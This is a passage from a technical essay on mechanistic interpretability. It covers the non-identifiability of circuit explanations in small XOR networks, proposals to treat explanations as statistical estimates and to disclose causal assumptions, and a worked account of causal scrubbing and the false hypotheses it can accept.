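The neuron h₁ also has two possible readings. It takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as true, and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. In the full network, both labels fit all four inputs because the other neurons already determine the answer.

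This example also suggests that the totals in the Grenoble study exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Of the 15 possible sets of hidden neurons in the handmade network, six pass the circuit test, but four of those are one of the working pairs plus extra neurons. The study counts two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, so a circuit with a superfluous neuron can count as incompatible with the same circuit without it. Requiring circuits to be minimal would leave two here. The need to choose between those two arises partly from the question being asked. The question of which sub-network could do the job alone has two correct answers, but the whole network adds the results of both.

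The team then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanation. The circuit counts are too low because the team had to skip circuits that included most of the network. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal match between an algorithm and the network's neurons, and none had only one circuit with only one interpretation.

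Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The decline was statistically significant only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

The team also tried a less artificial task, training a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 working circuits in the small final layers. Any of these can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many. The study doesn't show that large language models have the same problem, but the team asks anyone who thinks it disappears at scale to demonstrate why.

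### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. The Grenoble study applies the term to explanations. It distinguishes its rival explanations from accounts that differ harmlessly because they answer different questions about a system or describe it at different levels of detail. All the explanations it counted were for the same behaviour and came from the same procedure.

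Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether it matters that many explanations can pass the same test. If every trained network has its own underlying explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume, then most of the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network should be wrong, and a test that they all pass is inadequate.

A pragmatist would ask only whether an explanation helps people predict or control the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats this as a serious option and notes that Wu and colleagues appealed to the same standard when they defended DAS against the charge that it creates illusions. It also notes that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

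The comparison with mechanics doesn't fit the handmade XOR network very well. If h₁ and h₂ were its whole mechanism, deleting them would stop the network from computing XOR, but it still computes XOR without them. The explanations therefore make different predictions, although the circuit test never checks them. The same experiment is a problem for the pragmatist, because controlling a network can also require ruling out rival explanations. An engineer told about only one pair would fail to disable the behaviour.

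Deleting one part at a time wouldn't find both pairs, just as it can miss a backup component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this problem and adds that even when each step in a chain causally depends on the one before it, the last may not depend on the first. Suppose m = x for an input x, and the output is m². Changing x from 1 to −1 changes m, and changing m can change the output, but this change leaves the output at 1. Testing each arrow of a circuit separately therefore doesn't establish that the arrows together form a route by which the input affects the output.

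Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always identify one explanation either. The two pairs are the same size, and the Grenoble team asks why one extra node should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In its experiments, the team couldn't use simplicity to single out one explanation. It suggests requiring people to account for every part they leave out, and validating an explanation by several criteria instead of one.

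### Explanations as statistical estimates

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux (who also led the XOR study) and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like one of a drug's effect from a clinical trial. Anyone who offers an explanation would have to declare which questions about the network it should answer, how much weight each question gets, which forms of explanation are allowed, and how to measure the error in an answer.

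The wrong hypothesis H predicts x₂, but the network outputs x₁. If all the probability is on (0, 0) and (1, 1), H has no error. If 10% of the probability is on unequal inputs, its error is 10%. A million runs on equal inputs would give a very precise estimate of H's score, 100%, but wouldn't show which input matters.

Méloux and colleagues separate this from other statistical failures, which people often group together as "fragility":

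| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the random seed, the sample or the settings, or is one lucky result among many tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A concept is readable from the activations, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it |

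Standard statistical methods address estimation error, and comparing against a network with random weights catches many mismatches. Neither does much about non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem. They attribute it to underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that many models fit the same data. It mainly affects predictive methods such as probes, and they would reduce it by restricting the permitted explanations. When several mechanisms are each sufficient, the problem is overdetermination, which mainly affects methods that intervene, and more targeted interventions are needed.

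The handmade XOR network fits this account, since deleting each pair in turn shows that either is enough. The case of equal inputs fits less well, because causal abstraction uses interventions and yet still leaves the explanation underspecified. Restricting the permitted explanations wouldn't help, since the two versions of H are equally simple. Only an unequal input would distinguish them.

The proposal is also at an early stage. Méloux and colleagues concede that identifiability is still only an analogy in interpretability, because nobody has turned the field's questions into well-specified estimation problems.

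### Claims no stronger than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues focus on how claims are worded. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence they need, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but they can't call it "the" refusal mechanism or assume that it will withstand new attempts to trick the model. The top rung concerns a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered.

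Joshi and colleagues regard claims on the top rung as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a change to specified activations, because anyone with a network's weights can rerun the same prompt with different activations, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. It is much harder to establish which concept the change altered, for the same reasons that sentiment and topic are hard to separate.

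Their most useful idea for a formal language is the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. In their example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, so they belong to one class until someone tests them with a magnet. A researcher who has only equal inputs could likewise report the class {X₁, X₂} instead of choosing a member. For the XOR network, evidence from running circuits alone would support a class of 85 circuits. Reporting the whole class is more honest than publishing one circuit, but it requires the researcher to know the alternatives. In a large network nobody can list them all, so the class that a paper reports may be much smaller than the real one.

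### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state what must be true for their evidence to support their conclusion. They take the practice from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect is expected to say which assumptions allow it to do so. Their protocol has five requirements:

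1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

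Activation patching assumes that the circuit contains every causal pathway for the behaviour and that patching doesn't activate dormant ones. Causal abstraction assumes that the search found a genuine alignment and not a statistical artefact. Lin and Liu argue that the field usually discovers such assumptions after they fail. For example, work on sparse autoencoders attributed behaviour to individual features as if the network itself used the autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers later found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

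Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None tested whether its assumptions could fail, though three offered a partial check. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three more did so with caveats. The other two kept the measure separate from the claim, and both were studies of how such measures fail. One person classified all the papers, and Lin and Liu don't present the ten as a representative sample.

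In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, and they found between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a measure for an argument, depending on how disagreements were resolved. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. The evidence for a gap in the papers themselves therefore comes mainly from the ten papers in the first audit.

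They anticipate the objection that interpretability is engineering, and reply that engineers can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. They also address the worry that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate, answering that reviewers should check whether the assumptions and tests have any substance.

The protocol would help most when an assumption can be tested. Someone who explained the handmade XOR network by h₁ and h₂ would have to write that the circuit contains every pathway for the behaviour, and deleting the two neurons would show that it doesn't. For the equal inputs, they would have to write that no other feature always varies together with X₂. A reader could see from the dataset that this is false, but in a collection of real text, the correlated feature may be one that neither the author nor the reader has thought of.

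## Causal scrubbing, which turns an explanation into permitted swaps

Lin and Liu's protocol leaves researchers to work out which experiments would test their assumptions. In causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in December 2022, the experiment follows from the explanation. If an explanation is right, one could swap many activations between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. The experimenter makes those swaps and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

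### Behaviour as an average

Causal scrubbing requires the experimenter to define a behaviour as the average of a numerical function f over a dataset. To study why a network does well at a task, the experimenter includes the correct answer in each item of the dataset and has f run the network and compute its loss. The function then includes both the network and the loss calculation, and the method treats the two alike.

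The choice of dataset helps define the behaviour. To study how a language model continues repeated patterns, one could collect texts that contain some pair of words AB and end in A, with B as the expected next word. Texts that repeat similar words instead of identical ones would define a different behaviour. The number used to measure the behaviour can be something other than a loss. Redwood Research's appendix mentions work on an image model that used the correlation between a neuron's activation and the orientation of a curve.

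### What a hypothesis contains

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- **The low-level graph, L.** This computes f. Researchers may rewrite the network's original graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph gives the same value on every item in the dataset.
- **The high-level graph, H.** This is the explanation, as in causal abstraction.
- **The correspondence.** This matches each node of H to a different node of L. Wherever H has an arrow, L must have an arrow between the matching nodes. The input of H matches the input of L, and the output matches the output.

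Any node of L without a match is unimportant to the behaviour, according to the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing has no alignment map τ, so it doesn't translate activations into values of H. It uses H only to sort the items into groups. If node A in L matches node A′ in H, then A's activations on any two items that give A′ the same value should be interchangeable. This corresponds to the strictest reading of a label discussed earlier, in which later nodes use only the stated feature from A's activation.

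Two labels permit the same swaps if they sort the items into the same groups, as "the first number is more than 3" and "the first number is at most 3" do. Redwood Research acknowledges that comparing groups is a weaker test than checking that A represents A′, and that this comparison can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

### Two kinds of swap

In Redwood Research's main example, each item consists of three numbers and a label, true or false. L has nodes A, B and C, which read the numbers, and a node D, which reads A, B and C. The output node compares D with the label and gives the loss. According to the hypothesis, A tests whether the first number is more than 3, B tests the same for the second, and D tests whether at least one of those two numbers is more than 3. The hypothesis also says that the third number and node C don't matter.

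Take the items (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), which both have the label "true". The first number is more than 3 in both, so while the network runs on (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4). We can do the same for D, because at least one of the first two numbers in each item is more than 3. We can't do it for B, because 6 is more than 3 and 0 isn't.

The second kind of swap concerns whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. A's test involves only the first number, so the other two numbers that go into A can come from any item at all. These are the permitted swaps when the network runs on (5, 6, 7):

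| Part of L | Where the replacement can come from |
|---|---|
| D | Any item whose first or second number is more than 3 |
| A | Any item whose first number is more than 3 |
| B | Any item whose second number is more than 3 |
| C | Any item |
| Second and third numbers going into A | Any item |
| First and third numbers going into B | Any item |

Redwood Research compares a hypothesis to a blacklist of interventions. The hypothesis rules out certain swaps, and the experimenter may try all the others.

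### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm makes as many swaps as it can in each run. It starts at the output and works back towards the input:

1. Draw an item at random from the dataset. This is the reference item. Start at the output node.
2. If the current node is an input, return its value on the reference item.
3. Otherwise, draw another item at random, to supply all the unimportant nodes that feed into the current node.
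4. For each node of L that feeds into the current node, check whether it has a match in H that feeds into the current node's match.
5. If it does, draw a new item at random from those that agree with the reference item on the value of that node of H. Go to step 2 for the matching node of L, with the new item as its reference item.
6. If it doesn't, use its activation on the item from step 3.
7. Once the current node has all its incoming activations, compute its own activation and pass it on.
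8. Repeat the whole procedure many times and average the outputs.

This average is the scrubbed expectation. If the hypothesis is right, it should be close to the ordinary average of f.

A dataset of six items is small enough to do this by hand:

| Item | Numbers | First more than 3? | Second more than 3? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6, 7) | yes | yes | true |
| 2 | (8, 0, 4) | yes | no | true |
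| 3 | (6, 2, 1) | yes | no | true |
| 4 | (1, 9, 2) | no | yes | true |
| 5 | (1, 3, 5) | no | no | false |
| 6 | (2, 1, 9) | no | no | false |

Suppose we draw item 1 first. The label stays "true". For D we can draw any of items 1 to 4, and we get item 2, which becomes D's reference item. In item 2 the first number is more than 3 and the second isn't. So for A we draw from items 1, 2 and 3, and get item 3. For B we draw from items 2, 3, 5 and 6, and get item 5. For C we can draw any item, and we get item 6.

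A then takes its first number from item 3 and the other two from a random item, say item 4, so it runs on (6, 9, 2). B takes its second number from item 5 and the other two from a random item, say item 1, so it runs on (5, 3, 7). C runs on (2, 1, 9). D combines the three activations, and the output node compares the result with the label of item 1.

The second number in item 1 was 6, but B now receives a 3. This is allowed because, under the hypothesis, the output depends only on D's test, and at least one of the two numbers is still more than 3. Each new item has to agree only with the reference item one step nearer the output.

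To see what the method does with a wrong hypothesis, let f be 1 when the network's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Suppose A and B do carry out their tests and the network answers "true" if either succeeds. The ordinary average of f is 1, and so is the scrubbed expectation under the hypothesis above.

Suppose someone leaves out B and claims that D tests only the first number. B's activation then comes from a random item, and B's test succeeds for two items out of six.

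| Item drawn first | Effect of the swaps | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | A's test succeeds, so the answer is "true" | 1 |
| 4 | A's test fails, so the answer is "true" only if B's succeeds | 1/3 |
| 5 or 6 | A's test fails, so the answer is "false" only if B's fails too | 2/3 |

The scrubbed expectation is (3 + 1/3 + 4/3) / 6, or about 78%. The drop from 100% shows that the hypothesis is wrong.

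### A copy of the input for every path

In the run that began with item 1, the label, the relevant and irrelevant numbers for A, those for B, and the numbers for C all came from separate draws. An ordinary computational graph has only one input, so it can't represent this mix of inputs. Redwood Research therefore describes the swaps on a "treeified" graph, which has a separate copy of the input for every path from input to output. Replacing an activation then means replacing every copy of the input upstream of it.

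Treeification matters when one node feeds into several others. Suppose node N feeds into both P and Q. The algorithm reaches N twice, once through P and once through Q, and draws a separate item each time. P and Q can therefore receive different activations from N, which never happens in an ordinary run. If the network relies on some detail being the same in both places, and H doesn't include that detail, the swaps can disrupt the behaviour.

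The algorithm visits each important node once for every path from that node to the output, although it doesn't build the whole tree in advance. Suppose H has layers of two nodes, and each node takes input from both nodes in the previous layer. Every extra layer doubles the number of paths. Ten layers give 1,024 paths and thirty give over a billion, although H then has only about sixty nodes. A reply to a question under Redwood Research's post confirms that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, and mentions several efforts to fix this.

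The amount of computation depends less on the size of the network, because an unimportant node requires only an ordinary run on one item. Testing a simple explanation of a large network can therefore take fairly little computation. Redwood Research also applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The test of its most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in one run, 42 of which fed into a single attention head, one for each position in the sequence.

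### What "doesn't matter" means

In step 3, the same random item supplies the values of all the unimportant nodes that feed into a given node. The appendix discusses a graph in which unimportant nodes R and S feed into V, while unimportant nodes X and Y feed into Z. An experimenter could use one item for all four, one for each pair, or a separate item for each node. Redwood Research considers all three experiments reasonable but says they test slightly different hypotheses.

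For example, suppose that V adds R − S to its result, and that R and S both always equal the third number. In an ordinary run they cancel out. If we take both from (5, 6, 7), they still cancel, since 7 − 7 = 0. But if we take R from (5, 6, 7) and S from (8, 0, 4), V's result changes by 7 − 4 = 3. "R and S don't matter" could therefore mean that they have no effect on V's result when both come from the same input, which is true, or that V would work with any combination of their usual values, which is false.

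Separate draws permit more swaps, so they make the hypothesis more specific. The algorithm stops short of using a separate item for every unimportant node, because the result would then depend on how finely someone had divided the model into nodes. An attention layer treated as one node would receive one random item, while the same layer split into twelve heads would receive twelve. Redwood Research also wants the inputs to keep some of their normal correlations, though it isn't sure which ones matter. An experimenter who wants to change which nodes share an item can rewrite the graph.

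We can also include the unimportant nodes in H. For R and S, we merge them into one node and match it to a node of H that has the same value on every item, so any item can supply the merged node's activation. Claiming that something doesn't matter is then the same as claiming that it represents a feature that never varies, and the algorithm needs only the first kind of swap.

### The most random inputs that fit the hypothesis

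Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, give an equivalent description of causal scrubbing that doesn't mention the algorithm. They treeify both graphs and include the unimportant nodes in H. If the tree has n copies of the input, each scrubbed run uses a list of n items, so the algorithm defines a probability distribution over such lists. They prove that this distribution has the highest entropy of any that satisfies a constraint set by H. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. One fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and two independent flips have 2 bits.

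In scrubbed runs, the values arriving at each node of H must occur together as often as they do in ordinary runs. Among the six items above, both tests succeed only for item 1, so D′ must receive two successes in a sixth of scrubbed runs.

The algorithm meets this constraint because the reference item at every node has the same distribution as the dataset, however many swaps come before it. We draw D's reference item uniformly from the six items. The first number is more than 3 in half of them, so we draw A's item from items 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/2. Each of those three then has a probability of 1/3, which makes 1/6 overall, and the same is true of items 4, 5 and 6.

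To calculate the entropy, suppose each item is a pair of independent coin flips. Node P reads the first flip, node Q reads the second, and the output indicates whether they differ. The tree has two copies of the input. In an ordinary run, both copies are the same item, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. In a scrubbed run, P's copy keeps the reference item's first flip and gets a random second flip, while Q's copy gets a random first flip and keeps the reference item's second flip. The four flips are now independent, so the joint entropy is 4 bits, the maximum for two pairs of flips.

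The general proof goes through the tree from output to input, one node at a time. Let x stand for the values arriving at a node, y for the node's own value, and z for the values on the other branches. Since x determines y,

entropy(x, z) = entropy(x) + entropy(y, z) − entropy(y) − I(x; z | y)

The last term is the information that x and z share once y is known. The constraint fixes entropy(x) and entropy(y), and entropy(y, z) is as large as possible by the previous step of the proof. The last term can't be negative, so the total is largest when that term is zero. In the algorithm, this term is always zero because the draw that determines x depends on the rest of the tree only through y. With finitely many possible inputs, only one distribution reaches the maximum.

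The scrubbed inputs keep the relationships that matter under the hypothesis and are otherwise as random as possible. If the network relies on some other correlation in the data, scrubbing removes it, and the network's behaviour should change.

### Swaps the dataset doesn't allow

Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between items that agree exactly on a feature. If that feature, A′, is a continuous quantity, such as a length measured to ten decimal places, probably no two items agree. Each item can then replace only itself, so the procedure leaves A's activation unchanged and tests nothing about it.

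Rare features cause the same problem. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web pages probably contains only one such text. An experimenter could avoid this problem by writing new texts with the same property.

For continuous features, Redwood Research tried a generalised version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, which allows swaps between close matches. This raised further problems, including how to combine two hypotheses. Redwood Research also concedes that it is inconsistent to demand exact agreement for every swap and then accept hypotheses that preserve the behaviour only approximately.

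### The result as a prediction

Redwood Research says in an appendix that causal scrubbing can't be used like a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Redwood suspects that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. It regards explanations of networks as defeasible, meaning that a good argument for one can still be outweighed by a better argument against it.

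*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where the method goes wrong. In a comment on it, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, suggested a clearer way to think about a causal scrubbing result. He said the method computes one strong prediction of a hypothesis, namely that making all the swaps it permits won't change the average output. The experimenter then compares that prediction with what happens. Shlegeris regretted that he and his colleagues had instead presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

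A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, as in the earlier film review example, so a perfect score doesn't establish that the hypothesis is right.

A failed prediction is more informative. One reader of the original post worried that the method was too strict about which circuits count as real. Shlegeris replied that he doesn't see how a hypothesis that fits the format could be true and still fail, though he was unsure how bad a middling score is. His reply is convincing if the hypothesis's author intended it in the strictest sense. On a looser reading, the hypothesis can be true even if the network also uses something else from A, and the swaps can then fail.

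Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, although the hypothesis also predicts that any smaller set of them is harmless. In another comment, the method's creators defend this choice by saying that it gives a single number for the whole explanation. But Shlegeris wasn't sure that the full set always gives the most demanding experiment, and suggested that one could instead look for the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst.

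## False explanations that causal scrubbing accepts

Trying causal scrubbing on programs they wrote themselves helps researchers find out which false hypotheses pass. Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2023 with several small programs, testing the correct explanation of each alongside explanations they had deliberately made worse.

### Adding four digits in the wrong order

The first program sums four random digits by adding the first two, then the third, then the fourth. Scheurer and colleagues tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a program could add the digits. They measured the loss as squared error, which was 0 for the untouched program and 68.2 with shuffled labels.

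Only two of the 24 orders had a loss of about 0, and they differ just in which of the first two digits comes first. For the other orders, the loss rose with the number of steps that the hypothesis got wrong. Suppose the program runs on (4, 9, 6, 1) and someone claims that it adds the digits in reverse. The first node would then hold 1 + 6 = 7, so we could replace its activation with the one from (0, 0, 3, 4), where the last two digits also add up to 7. But the node actually holds 13 on the first input and 0 on the second, so after the swap the program outputs 0 + 6 + 1 = 7 instead of 20.

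Causal scrubbing is less able to detect errors about what happens inside a single node. Another program compared two digits from 1 to 9 by testing whether 1/x₁ is less than 1/x₂. Under the hypothesis that it tests whether x₁ is greater than x₂, the loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. The two tests agree on all positive numbers, so the hypothesis is right about the output, but a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the steps. The tests disagree on 1 and −1, so applying the hypothesis beyond the dataset would lead to mistakes.

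Shlegeris pointed out in a comment that this limitation applies to each node separately. If H has one node for "sort the list", causal scrubbing can't tell quicksort from mergesort. If H splits quicksort into several nodes, the swaps will disrupt a network that uses mergesort. Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommend more specific hypotheses.

### Errors that cancel

Their other examples are more serious, because the hypotheses are wrong even about the output. In the first, the input is two bits, all four combinations are equally common, and the label is the XOR of the bits. The program returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second, so scrubbing replaces each input with a random input with the same second bit.

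| Input | Label | Output | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The swaps make the program worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so the average error stays at 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. They score the hypothesis at 100% loss recovered, but shuffled labels also produce an error of 0.5. This means 0% and 100% on the scale correspond to the same error, so the percentage is undefined.

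Their next example avoids this problem. Each input is a list of numbers such as (4, 9, 6, 1), in which the last number is always 1 or −1. The label is the sum, here 20, but the program adds 2 too many and outputs 22. Its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
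| 1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 1 or −1 | the same | 1/2 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, while shuffled labels give 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The recovery is exactly 100% only because the loss is the absolute error. With squared error, the loss would rise from 4 to 6, but shuffled labels would give 55.5, so the hypothesis would still recover about 96%, a score at which few researchers would reject an explanation.

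The permitted swaps never changed the output in the film review example, but here they change it in half of all runs, and the resulting increases and decreases in loss cancel in the average. This can happen only if the network makes mistakes. If the loss is 0 on every item, no swap can lower it, so nothing can offset the increases. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise particular caution with networks that do poorly on the task.

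### A hypothesis that supplies the answers

Redwood Research had already described a false hypothesis that makes a network look much better than it is. The network plays a guessing game. In each round it receives a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, and has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number. The two modes are equally common and score differently:

| Mode | Right guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
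|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute the hash, so its guesses are right half the time. Guessing earns 0.5 points on average in EASY mode and loses 5 in HARD mode. The network therefore guesses in EASY mode and outputs "I don't know" in HARD mode, for an overall average of 0.25 points.

Someone proposes the hypothesis H that the network outputs its usual guess in EASY mode and the correct bit in HARD mode. Scrubbing then replaces each round with a random round for which H gives the same bit. Half of these replacements are EASY rounds in which the network guesses that bit, and half are HARD rounds in which it outputs "I don't know".

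| Mode | Average score | Average after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| EASY | 0.5 | half of 0.5, or 0.25 |
| HARD | 0 | half of 10, or 5 |
| Both | 0.25 | 2.625 |

In a HARD round, H contains the correct bit, and the experimenter uses H to choose the replacement, so the right answers come from that choice. Causal scrubbing never compares H's output with the network's. That comparison would show that the two differ in every HARD round.

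If we treat the result as a prediction, as Shlegeris later recommended, this hypothesis fails, because it predicts no change in the average and the average rises tenfold. The rise is dangerous when it hides a second mistake. Suppose the network also has a component that adds 2.375 points per round on some other task, but adds nothing on average when its activation comes from another round. The network's true average is then 2.625. If H also includes the claim that this component is unimportant, scrubbing removes the 2.375 points but adds the same amount from the HARD rounds. The scrubbed average is therefore also 2.625, and the hypothesis passes despite two serious errors.

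### Missing inhibition and separated noise

The guessing game is contrived, but Redwood Research describes two ways in which the same thing could happen in an ordinary network.

Causal scrubbing can accept an explanation that leaves out a component that suppresses another. A network may rely on a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, and have other components that suppress it. On inputs where the rule works, those components only hurt performance. Redwood Research gives the example of GPT-2's "negative name mover" heads, which work against the heads that pick the right name.

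For example, suppose we measure the network's performance by how much higher it scores the right name than the wrong one. The rule of thumb adds 5 to this margin, an inhibiting head subtracts 2, and a third, unnoticed head adds 2, so the margin is 5. If the hypothesis includes only the rule of thumb, scrubbing replaces the other two activations with those from a random sentence with different names. On average these add nothing, so the margin is still 5. The researcher would conclude that the rule explains everything, and would miss both the inhibition and the helpful head.

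Causal scrubbing can also accept a false explanation that treats correlated errors as independent. Suppose the network's output contains two error terms that are each 1 or −1 and always equal. Their sum is then 2 or −2, which gives a squared error of 4. If scrubbing draws the two terms from separate inputs, they have opposite signs half the time and cancel out, so the average squared error falls to 2.

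A second mistake can again offset this reduction in error. Suppose another component correctly contributes a term g to the output, which is also 1 or −1. If H calls this component unimportant, scrubbing gives g the wrong sign half the time, which adds 2 to the average squared error and brings it back to 4, its value for the untouched network.

Errors like these could arise when a neuron represents several unrelated features, because each feature then interferes with the others. If two later parts of the network both receive the interference and H ignores the connection, scrubbing can sample the interference separately for each part. Redwood Research cites one of its own experiments on the bracket-checking network as a real case.

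### Checking each example

The simplest remedy for cancellation is to look at the loss on individual examples before averaging. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this and report that Redwood Research had begun to do it. One commenter proposed averaging the absolute change in loss across examples. In both of Scheurer and colleagues' cancellation examples, the loss changes in half of the runs. The average absolute change is 0.5 for the two-bit program and 1 for the sum, so neither false hypothesis would pass. The commenter noted that two opposite effects could still cancel within one example, though this seems less likely in practice.

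Others wanted to compare the scrubbed output with the original output, which would reveal changes that don't affect the loss. One reader of Redwood Research's appendix imagined a network that has learned sin(x), evaluated on data where every label is 0. A hypothesis whose swaps turned the output into cos(x) would leave the average squared error unchanged, since both functions are equally far from 0 on average.

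The reply was that this wouldn't catch everything either. Suppose the network computes

sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

with a separate component for each term. A hypothesis that mentions only the first component gets the output exactly right if the other two always cancel. Under the standard algorithm they do, because both take their activations from the same random item.

Redwood Research prefers averages because part of what a network does may be noise, and an explanation that had to match every output would also need to account for the noise. By that standard, even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. A reply under the post by Scheurer and colleagues adds that researchers may only want to know why a network performs well on average, so that they can predict whether it will do well on a new kind of data.

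A critic in the same discussion argued that this goal requires more detail, because a component that makes little difference on the old data could be crucial on the new data or ruin the network's performance on it. The example of the sum with an offset supports the critic. If a list ends in 50, someone who believed that the program ignores the last number would expect the output to leave out the 50 and add 2, for an error of 48. The actual error would be 2. The hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss on the original data but makes a very poor prediction about new data, and predicting behavior on new data was the reason for wanting an explanation.

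Later work on circuits found that the choice matters in trained networks as well. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They used resampling ablation and compared the circuit's and the model's probabilities for each possible next word. The circuits for picking the right name and for completing code documentation both failed on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* also reports large variation between individual inputs, whichever kind of ablation the experimenter chooses.

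### The worst permitted swaps

Shlegeris suggested a stricter test, in which the experimenter looks for the permitted swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. For the sum with an offset, the worst choice is to replace the last number with 1 every time. Lists that already end in 1 keep their error of 2, while lists that end in −1 now have an error of 4. The average error rises from 2 to 3, which exposes the mistake in the hypothesis.

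Scheurer and colleagues thought that an adversarial test would handle their main examples, but expected a maximum to be less smooth than an average and to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. The test could also penalize useful approximations too heavily. In a network with random noise, the worst swap would use the activation with the largest error, so an explanation that was right about everything except the noise could still score very badly.

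### Additions by an adversary

Redwood Research proposed a different adversarial test, based largely on ideas from ARC. One person or program offers a hypothesis, and an adversary tries to add details to it that change the scrubbed average as much as possible. The adversary can add anything important that the original hypothesis left out.

The test requires combining two hypotheses, an operation Redwood Research calls a join. The joined hypothesis permits a swap only if both originals permit it. To build its graph, one gives the two high-level graphs the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary, and then pairs their values at each node. Two items' activations can replace each other only if the items agree on both values.

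In the guessing game, the adversary can add the mode. A HARD round can then replace only another HARD round, so the network outputs "I don't know" in all of them, and the game's average falls back to 0.25. Similar additions expose most of the other examples:

| Example | Original | Scrubbed | What the adversary adds | Scrubbed after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits (error) | 0.5 | 0.5 | The first bit, when the second is 1 | 0.75 |
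| Guessing game with the extra component (score) | 2.625 | 2.625 | The mode | 0.25 |
| Missing inhibition (margin) | 5 | 5 | The inhibiting head | 3 |
| Separated noise, with g left out (squared error) | 4 | 4 | The link between e₁ and e₂ | 6 |
| Sum with an offset (error) | 2 | 2 | Any finer grouping of the lists | 2 |

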